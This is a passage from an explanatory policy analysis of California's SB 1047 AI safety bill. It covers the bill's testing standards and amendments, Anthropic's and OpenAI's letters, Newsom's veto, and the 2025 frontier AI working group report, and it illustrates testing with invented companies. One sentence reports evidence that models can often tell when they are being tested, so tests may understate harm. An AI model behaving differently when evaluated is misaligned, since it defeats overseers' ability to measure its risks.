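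SB 1047 borrowed its level of confidence from auditing but had no such rules. Each developer would have chosen its own tests and passing scores, and a court might have judged them later. In the earlier example of 100 models, a model that passed the weaker test still had a 29% chance of being dangerous, which no auditor would call reasonable assurance. A model that passed the better test had about a 4% chance, close to the risk that many auditors accept. But auditors can estimate how much their sampling misses, while developers of frontier models could not say which of the two tests they had.

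### Did the bill demand proof of safety?

Opponents often argued that no company could meet the standard. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) said the exemption would force developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training began. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that no developer could predict every use of a model, and CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, repeated her argument in August.

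The most direct reply is Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It agrees with the Caltech researchers who opposed the bill that proving every use safe would be "virtually impossible", since it is hard to bring out everything a model can do and best practices for doing so are still developing. But when the Caltech letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance and explicitly stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

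The rest of the text supports Brookings on this point. A developer needed assurance only that its model posed no unreasonable risk of leading to a critical harm, such as mass casualties. A company would not have violated the standard merely by failing to consider how criminals might use its model to write phishing emails.

Critics also objected to what executives had to sign. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote to Newsom that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* quotes the line with approval. Under the June and July texts, executives certified compliance with the bill, not outcomes. But compliance included not releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, so an executive who signed was also vouching for the company's judgment of that risk. An honest misjudgment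 would still not have been perjury, as Wiener told two investment firms in a reply that Brookings quotes.

The complaint about missing standards is harder to answer. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, told lawmakers the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". In a letter to the Assembly speaker on August 19, the House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill depended on "significantly underdeveloped". That description was fair, as OpenAI's inconclusive biology trial had shown in January.

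A lack of standards does not make a duty impossible to meet. Courts often judge whether a company behaved reasonably in a new field, and the committee had already reduced the bill's reliance on outside standards by asking developers to consider official guidance instead of implementing all of it. The problem the critics had identified was predictability. A company could do serious work, name tests it sincerely believed were sufficient and still lose in court, because no one had agreed on what "sufficient" meant.

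Supporters thought this was a normal burden to place on companies building such systems. On August 7, while reasonable assurance was still the standard, two pioneers of modern AI, a legal scholar and the co-author of the field's standard textbook called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Researchers were divided over whether the bill asked too much, but neither side had a test that would clearly meet the standard.

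### Modifications by other people

The objection is strongest for models that other people might make from the original, although critics were least precise on this point. A protocol had to name tests giving reasonable assurance about the developer's own model and every "covered model derivative", including copies that anyone else had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with more operations than that became the responsible developer.

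The limit was high. According to the committee, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly 10^25 operations. Someone could therefore have used about three times that much computing power to modify a covered model, and the original developer would still have had to vouch for the result. At the bill's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million.

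The committee doubted that any developer could do this, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible". It noted that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer could reasonably test what a few thousand harmful examples do to its model, but could not try everything that someone might do with $30 million.

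The word "unreasonable" also eases the duty here, because few people have $30 million to spend on making a model dangerous, and a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can limit what customers do to it. Open-weight developers have no such control. The June amendments relieved them of the duty to be able to shut down copies that others controlled, but made no similar exception to the testing duty. An open-weight developer would have needed evidence that its model stayed acceptably safe after others had modified it, and for a model with dangerous skills, such evidence might not exist. The committee's amendments also changed the computing limit from 25% of the computing power used to train the original model, as in the June 5 text, to 3 × 10^25 operations, and gave the Division power to change it from 2027.

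### Companies behind the frontier

Abolishing the exemption raised costs most for the companies least likely to build something dangerous. In mid-2024, there was a good chance that the first models above 10^26 operations would have no hazardous capabilities, and the exemption would have excused such models from duties under the bill.

Tern, the invented company whose model was weaker than Osprey's, had escaped nearly all of the bill's duties. Under the June text, it needed a shutdown capability, a protocol with named tests, and security that could resist sophisticated attackers, all before training. From 2028, it would also need an auditor. Guarding the weights of a model weaker than one already on sale does little for public safety.

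Tern could have avoided some of this expense. The new text did not prevent a company from arguing that its model was too weak to pose an unreasonable risk, and Tern could have included benchmark comparisons with a stronger, well-tested model among its tests. That would have spared it most of the costly biology and hacking evaluations, but not the security measures, paperwork or certifications.

The public would also have benefited, because a mistake in Osprey's clearance would no longer have spread to Tern. Tern would have had to examine its own model before release and explain its reasoning in a document the state could read. Whether that would have justified the expense depends on how often models turn out stronger than their developers forecast.

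The committee could have kept the exemption for finished models only. That would have addressed its objection to judging models before they exist, while still letting a company drop the remaining duties if its tests showed that its model was harmless.

### The auditor's certificate

From January 1, 2028, the June text would have barred a developer from using or releasing a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor. The Division would have accredited the auditors, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. The text thus included the compulsory audits that the Future of Life Institute had wanted in April.

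The committee said that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was strictly true because no official would have approved a model. But a company that could not find an accredited auditor willing to sign would have had to keep its model off the market. The auditor would have certified compliance, not safety, but compliance depended on whether the company's tests were sufficient. The bill left that question open, so a private firm would have had to judge it. The start date gave auditors three and a half years to work out how to do so.

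This requirement lasted about two weeks. In the July 3 text, which followed a 9–1 vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the Legislature replaced the certificate with a yearly independent audit, also from 2028. The auditor would assess what the developer had done to comply, list any violations, examine its internal controls and sign the report. The auditor had to follow best practices but did not need state accreditation. The new text also no longer tied the audit to release, so a company could have released a model months before any outsider had checked its tests.

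## August 2024: from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

By July 2024, SB 1047 required every developer of a covered model to name, before training began, tests that would give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could seek large fines from a developer that fell short, even if its model had hurt nobody. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On July 23, Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it would support the bill only if the Legislature made a long list of changes. The committee passed the bill on August 15 with many of them. The best-known change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

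### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's main complaint was about what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for missing a standard before anything has gone wrong. It thought this approach suited mature industries, where people know what works, but feared that state officials would be wrong about which precautions prevent AI catastrophes. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting. Applying the policy to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic had an interest in lighter rules, but it also had more experience than most of running such a policy, and it told Wicks that the burden was reasonable for a company able to train a covered model.

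It proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, but the state would not judge what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that had no protocol, ignored or lied about the one it had, or was creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had used the model to cause it.

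Anthropic compared the misuse of an AI model with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. Courts don't blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Deterrence is weakest for the harms the bill was about, because damages after a mass-casualty attack may exceed what a company can pay. Damages also come too late for the victims. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that skeptics of catastrophic risk "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril, but most of the harm would fall on other people.

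In the letter, Anthropic also asked for a lower standard of precision and reproducibility for test descriptions written before training, because a training run can last months and a company can't list every test in advance. It also wanted to remove wording that could be read as forbidding outside testers to examine a model until the company had tested it.

### What Wiener accepted

According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares the main requests with the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024).

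| Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Leave the content of protocols to companies | No. Protocols still had to meet a list of requirements |
| Limit action before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly. Fines required harm or an imminent threat, but courts could issue orders over any violation |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Yes, and also before one |
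| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over three of its tasks |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Yes, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Relax the advance description of tests | Partly. Specific tests were due before release instead of before training |
| Instead of deletion of a model as a remedy, allow a minimal number of highly secured copies to remain | Partly. The bill no longer mentioned deletion, but it did not add this alternative, and courts could order any appropriate relief |
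| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | No. The limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to identify large customers | No |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing power | Yes |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments abolished the Division because critics worried about "excessive institutional overhead". California's existing Government Operations Agency would update the computing thresholds, publish safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve all three, would grow from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. Developers would have to consider the agency's guidance but not follow it.

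Removing the perjury penalty changed less than it appeared to. Executives still had to sign statements of compliance, and Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would cover those statements. Wiener's office said opponents had misrepresented the old provision, which had never covered honest mistakes.

The limit on fines was a bigger concession. Calvin said it answered concerns about "premature enforcement". A developer could now face a fine only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the $500 million threshold in the definition of critical harm. The maximum fine stayed at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but as a share of the cost of the computing power used for training. Fines would apply only from 2026.

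Companies now had to publish their protocols, partly because the amended bill no longer created the Division, which would have received the full versions. This gave the public more access than the earlier version had. Companies could redact a protocol only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full version, and a company that materially changed its protocol had 30 days to publish the new one.

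Calvin explained the new standard by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Critics had been making that argument since the spring.

### The testing clause in three versions

The clause that told developers what their tests had to achieve went through three main forms.

| | April 16 | June 20 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out before training | Specific tests and results | Specific tests and results | A testing procedure |
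| Question the tests address | Does the model have a hazardous capability, or come close to one? | Do the model and its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | Same as June |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | "Reasonable assurance" that they do not | "Reasonable care to evaluate if" they do |
| Safeguards | Could not support a finding that the model lacked the capability | Could count as part of the case | Counted "as appropriate" |
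| Later modifications | Explain how outside experts will fine-tune the model | Explain how the tests assess the risks | Explain how the procedure assesses the risks |

The April and June versions set a standard for the evidence, requiring a developer to show that its tests, if they came out as planned, would justify a conclusion about the model. The enrolled version instead set a standard for the developer's conduct. The testing procedure had to be one that a careful company would use to find out whether the model's risk was unreasonable. A procedure could meet this requirement whatever the result, but a separate provision banned the model's release if the tests showed that the risk was unreasonable.

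Reasonable care suited what a developer could know, such as whether it had used the best methods available, how many attempts it had made and what its competitors did. A developer did not know how many dangerous models its tests would miss, so it could not say how much assurance a pass gave.

The amendment also dropped the requirement that a company name, before it had a model, the results it would accept. Under the enrolled text, Osprey, the invented frontier company, could have seen its model solve nine of the 20 biology problems and then decided that nine was acceptable. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them, but a promise to run a particular test would meet that condition without a passing score.

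Calvin explained the change by saying that testing is iterative, so a company may be unable to specify its tests in advance. That is true of tests nobody has invented yet, but it is a poor reason to excuse a company from setting thresholds for the tests it already uses. The bill could have required those thresholds while letting developers add other tests.

### What the enrolled bill still required

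Before using a covered model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, or releasing it to the public, a developer had to:

- assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- record the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years
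- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it

The exception for evaluation dealt with Anthropic's worry about outside testers, because a company could now give them the model before completing these steps.

The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. This ban did not mention reasonable care, and its text allowed two readings. Read literally, a company that tested carefully but wrongly concluded that its model was safe would have broken the ban by releasing it. But *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, describes an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. A court might therefore have asked how the risk looked at the time of release, which would bring the ban close to the reasonable-care standard.

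Within 30 days of first use or release, and every year afterward, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement had to give the outcome of the assessment, describe the testing behind it, and estimate the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. The June text had required these details only in the yearly filing.

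Annual independent audits would have started on January 1, 2026, two years earlier than under the July text. The Government Operations Agency's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have had only general best practices to follow. Auditors would have had to identify any violation of the developer's duties, so a private firm would have had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it would have had to publish a redacted report.

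The auditor was also the only outsider with a clear right to see the test records. The enrolled text required developers to publish the protocol and the audit report, but only to keep the test records. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a blogger's clause-by-clause reading that favors the bill, says instead that developers would have to publish their safety test results and that the public could examine and replicate them.

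The final text broadened the range of harms a careful company would test for. The June text had excluded harms from any information that was already public, while the final text excluded only harms from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get without a covered model. Calvin gave the example of a model that does an expert's work of combining obscure virology papers. Harm from that information would now count, so a trial like OpenAI's would again have measured something relevant under the bill.

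The other definition contains what looks like a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a covered model derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone spent $50,000 training to answer questions about weapons would be neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the duty to evaluate derivatives would not have applied to it. This was probably unintended. Mowshowitz took the original developer to be responsible for cheap fine-tuning, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. The protocol still had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning regardless of cost.

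### How a court would judge reasonable care

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. It means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and a driver, a surgeon or a factory owner who takes less may have to pay for the harm that results. A court looks at how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and what preventing it would have cost. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put this as an inequality. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

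*B* < *P* × *L*

Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows why reasonable care requires more as the possible loss grows. A precaution that would be excessive for a photo app may be the minimum for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

The enrolled bill listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive":

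1. the quality of its safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
3. whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
4. how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

The comparison with competitors gives each company a reason to keep up, and because the bill made protocols public, each could see what the others promised. But if every company tests badly, an average protocol looks adequate. In 1932, Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs did not carry them, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. The Legislature did not make the four factors conclusive, so courts could take the same view of AI testing.

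### Osprey's thin testing

Suppose the enrolled bill had become law. Osprey trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. Osprey promises in its protocol to test the model's hacking skills on a practice copy of a power company's network. The testers make 20 attempts without specialist hacking tools, and the model never gets past the step that would give it control of the equipment. Osprey records this, signs its statement and releases the model. Two competitors with similar models have published protocols that call for 150 attempts with such tools. A year later, a criminal group gets Osprey's model past that step and causes $600 million in damage to a regional grid.

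If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts, Osprey had a 67% chance of missing the skill with 20 attempts and would have had a 5% chance with 150.

Osprey can say that it followed its protocol, which counts in its favor. But the protocol was mediocre, because it did not say how many attempts the testers would make or what tools they would use. Both competitors had better protocols, which Osprey could have read before the release. Its investigation was thin for a harm this large. The records it had to keep would probably hurt it most, because an expert witness could use them to rerun the test, then add the missing attempts and tools and show the court the results.

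Osprey might reply that more testing was not worth the cost. Suppose it would have cost $1 million, there was a 10% chance the model had the skill, and Osprey would have fixed the problem if it had found one. If an undetected skill had a 5% chance of leading to a $600 million attack, the extra testing would have prevented an expected loss of about $1.9 million, so skipping it was negligent by Hand's formula. If the chance of an attack was only 1%, the figure falls to about $370,000, which is less than the testing would have cost, so skipping it looks reasonable. Nobody knows which probability is right, so a court would probably rely on the competitors' practice, which shows that companies in the same position thought the testing worth doing.

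The Attorney General would also have to show that the violation caused the harm. Osprey would argue that the criminals could have used another model. The final text covered only harms that the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. This defense would be weak if the competitors' better tests had led them to better safeguards.

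If Osprey lost, the fine for a first violation would be at most $40 million, based on the bill's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which might be many times larger.

Without the attack, the Attorney General could not have sought a fine for Osprey's poor testing unless the threat was imminent, but could have asked a court to order better tests. According to Calvin, a court would grant such an order only if the wrongdoing threatened irreparable injury.

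### A lower duty or a more familiar one

Mowshowitz called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard". He still welcomed the bill, partly because everyone already owes reasonable care under existing law and nobody would have to prove a model safe. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* makes the same point about existing law. On that view, the amendment mostly replaced an unusual phrase with one that judges routinely apply. The earlier Brookings argument also supports this view, because if reasonable assurance never meant proof, the new wording was a smaller change than the bill's opponents implied.

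Osprey failed both standards. Its test had a 67% chance of missing the danger, so it gave no reasonable assurance, and using it when competitors ran much better tests was not reasonable care.

The competitor that made 150 attempts used the best methods available and found nothing. Under the June text, it also needed a high level of confidence that the risk was acceptable, and a court could have decided that no existing test provided that much. Under the enrolled text, its testing would very likely have been enough. The amendment therefore lowered the duty for a company doing the best work possible, because the science could not yet support the confidence that the June text required, but it changed little for a careless company.

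Negligence law normally starts with an injury, but SB 1047 applied the familiar standard of reasonable care to a company's tests and safeguards before anyone was hurt. Existing law was also less clear about whether a developer would be responsible when a stranger used its model to commit a crime.

Narrowing the fines probably weakened the bill more than changing the standard did. A company that skipped its tests risked a fine under the July text, but only a court order to do them under the final text, unless its violation led to harm. Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after large harms. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, incorrectly wrote that the Attorney General could now seek a court order only after an event; the enrolled text put no such condition on court orders. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported experts' complaints that amendments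 made at the direction of tech companies had undermined the bill.

Many opponents thought the changes did not go far enough. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED he was glad the bill had become "less bad" but that it still regulated hypothetical risks of the technology instead of concrete risks of its uses. The House Science Committee Democrats credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but said substantial problems remained. Neither objection depended on whether the developer owed assurance or care. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who had called the bill a bare minimum, argued that the companies it covered should be able to meet basic testing requirements and asked why AI should face less scrutiny than drugs or aircraft.

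### The letters of August 21

Six days after the committee vote, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Anthropic had promised support only if the Legislature made all the changes it proposed, so the letter fell short of an endorsement.

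Anthropic listed honesty as the first benefit. Some companies had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic also thought that linking liability to the quality of a protocol would push companies to invest in the science of testing. It expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

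Anthropic still worried about who would interpret the standard. Auditors had to check compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, under rules that the Government Operations Agency would write. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before any harm occurred. As best Anthropic understood, these provisions would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but it found the wording ambiguous. It also suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

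On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and companies leaving California. OpenAI did not object to the testing clause, the standard of care or the release ban. It supported the aim of deploying frontier models safely and said its voluntary commitments to the White House had reinforced its existing practices.

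Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to state officials overseeing protocols for weapons risks. But that objection applied to any state law on the subject, so softening the duty to test further would not have resolved it. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day.

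## September 2024 to June 2025: the veto and the working group's report

By the time SB 1047 reached Newsom, the Legislature had softened the bill's testing duties without removing them. The Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9. The Legislature did not override Newsom's veto. An override would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

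### The campaign for Newsom's signature

Technology trade groups led the September campaign for a veto. The signers of their letter to Newsom included NetChoice, the Bay Area Council, TechFreedom and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Newsom also faced pressure from two fellow California Democrats, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill.

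At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom on September 9 in support of the bill. They thought the companies could feasibly test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm. OpenAI and Meta themselves opposed the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also sent letters of support, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, backed the bill too.

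Most polls found that voters supported SB 1047, but advocates paid for most of the polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, surveyed 1,000 California voters in July 2024. Respondents read arguments from both sides, and 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). Republicans favored it by 44% to 33%. AIPI ran a September poll with an economist who opposed the bill, which makes slanted wording less likely. Supporters still outnumbered opponents (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

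Two groups tied to the bill's sponsors also commissioned polls. A David Binder Research poll for the Center for AI Safety found that 77% of California voters supported requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems for safety risks before release. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

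The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got a very different answer. In Bold Decision's *august 2024 statewide survey polling memo sb 1047* (2024), only a little over a quarter of likely voters supported the idea, and 51% preferred federal rules, while 25% preferred state ones. The question told respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In the American Prospect article *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, Lovely (2024) accused the industry of using a push poll, a survey designed to spread an argument.

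### What Newsom objected to

Most of the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* concerned which models the bill covered. The table compares his reasons with the enrolled text.

| Newsom's objection | The enrolled bill | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing power decide coverage, whatever the actual risk | Covered models cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations; a state agency could later change the computing threshold | Choice of models |
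| Smaller, specialized models may be as dangerous | Covered a smaller model only if someone had made it from a covered one | Choice of models |
| No account of high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data | Same duties for every covered model, however customers used it | Mostly choice of models |
| No "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities behind it | Companies had to assess each model and record their tests | Testing |
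| Rules must keep pace with the technology | Companies chose their own tests; the agency would issue guidance | Both |

Newsom did not explain what he meant by a trajectory analysis. He presumably wanted the state to study how quickly dangerous capabilities were growing before it imposed duties. But much of the evidence for such a study would have come from the bill itself, which required companies to send the Attorney General statements about their testing. Several years of those statements would have shown how capabilities were changing.

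Newsom's argument about smaller models looked stronger within four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to the leading American reasoning models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at less than $6 million, far below SB 1047's threshold. But this is a reason to cover more models, and it doesn't make it safe to leave the largest ones untested. Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because of its focus on model size. He didn't extend that warning to the tests themselves, although passing them is weak evidence of safety.

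Newsom's complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" is weaker, because its duties fell on the developer and concerned only critical harms. One customer may use a model to draft emails while another asks it about pathogens, so the usual uses are a poor guide to what a developer should test. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that once companies have built unsafe systems, nobody can enforce restrictions on their use, either on the users or on the systems.

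Newsom did not criticize the general duty to test, the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on release, the audits or the rule that outsiders must be able to replicate the tests. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He did not claim that the required testing was impossible. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the general duty to test but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticized. So either he changed his mind about thresholds or his veto message did not give all his reasons. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

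### The working group

Newsom asked three academics to help the state work out what guardrails it needed: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie as lead writers. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had called SB 1047 a bare minimum, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had opposed it.

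The group published the draft on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 comments. Academia, industry and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on June 17. The group declined to argue for or against any particular bill.

By then California could rely less on the federal government. Newsom's veto message had cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in June his administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. In May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, a proposal the Senate rejected in July. In The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, Singer said the federal conversation had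 "completely shifted" since the draft.

### Why evidence came first

The group based its reasoning on what the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts under Bengio, calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof it may act too late, especially if capabilities jump. The group proposed starting with rules that generate evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting, and basing later rules on that evidence.

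It also raised doubts about the tests. Bommasani and colleagues called current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". Testers had few elicitation methods and no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. Scores on multiple-choice exams written for humans could be a poor guide to what a model does in practice. There was also new evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a test might understate the harm a model would do after release.

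The group did not conclude that these problems ruled out a legal standard for test results, but it proposed neither such a standard nor a duty to run particular tests. It wanted developers to disclose what they had tested, and the state to decide later whether to require more.

The group accepted more kinds of evidence than Newsom's phrase "demonstrable risks" might suggest, including simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries. It noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. It also told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. Every version of SB 1047 had made a similar distinction.

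Between the draft and the final report, the group added new evidence that the risks were growing:

- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.
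- OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of virology questions.

Most of this came from documents that the companies had published voluntarily. The public learned a great deal from them, which supports the case for disclosure. The documents also weaken Newsom's position that the state should wait for evidence, since the companies themselves were reporting warning signs within nine months of the veto.

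### Trust, but verify

The group summarized its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state would trust them to design the tests, assess the risks and publish what they find. To let others check those claims, the group wanted independent evaluations of the models, protection from retaliation for employees who report misconduct, and a government system to collect reports of harm after release.

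Each check catches a different failure. An outside evaluator may find a skill that the company's testers missed, while an employee may know that the company found it but left it out of its report. Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. The group saw disclosure as a means to accountability and warned that companies can mislead the public even when evidence against them exists.

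The working group also expected disclosure to change companies' incentives. If companies have to publish their safety practices and others can verify them, a company with weak practices stands out, and the group hoped this would start a "race to the top". It also expected companies with good, verified practices to face less risk from lawsuits, and those with poor practices to face more.

The group thought this would place little burden on companies, because they already produced much of the information for their own use. That is plausible for test results a company already has, but less so for outside testing, which takes staff time and access to unreleased models.

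The First Amendment was another reason to ask companies for facts, such as the number of test attempts. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. A company's conclusion that a risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion, so a state probably takes a larger legal risk by requiring companies to publish such judgments.

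To encourage testing, the working group suggested that developers that did sufficient testing before release and published a summary might not have to report some incidents afterward. But incident reports are most useful when the tests have missed something, so this exemption would remove a check that could show the tests weren't good enough. Someone would also have to decide what counted as "sufficient" testing, a problem SB 1047 had faced from the start.

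### What to disclose about tests

The group wanted developers to publish their assessments of a model's capabilities and risks from before release, whether their own staff or outsiders had carried them out. It worried that the public might take the mere existence of tests as an assurance of safety. For outside evaluations, it therefore asked for details that would help readers judge the result:

- how much time the evaluators had and how deep their access was
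- whether the developer paid them
- whether the developer limited what they could disclose

Suppose Osprey, the invented frontier company, pays a security firm to test its new model. The firm gets three days with a version that refuses hacking requests, and Osprey can block publication of the results. Osprey then announces that outside experts found no serious hacking ability. The announcement is true but is almost no evidence that the model can't hack, and readers could see why if they knew about the time limit, the refusals and Osprey's control over publication.

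The group cited the testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which many people learned only after the company announced a record score. Readers needed to know this, even though it did not prove that the score was wrong.

The group was less specific about developers' own tests. It asked for transparency about risks, safeguards and safety cases, the structured arguments that companies use to justify a release. It did not list the facts that determine how informative a negative result is, such as how many attempts the testers made and whether they fine-tuned the model. A company could therefore satisfy much of this recommendation without disclosing how thoroughly it had tested.

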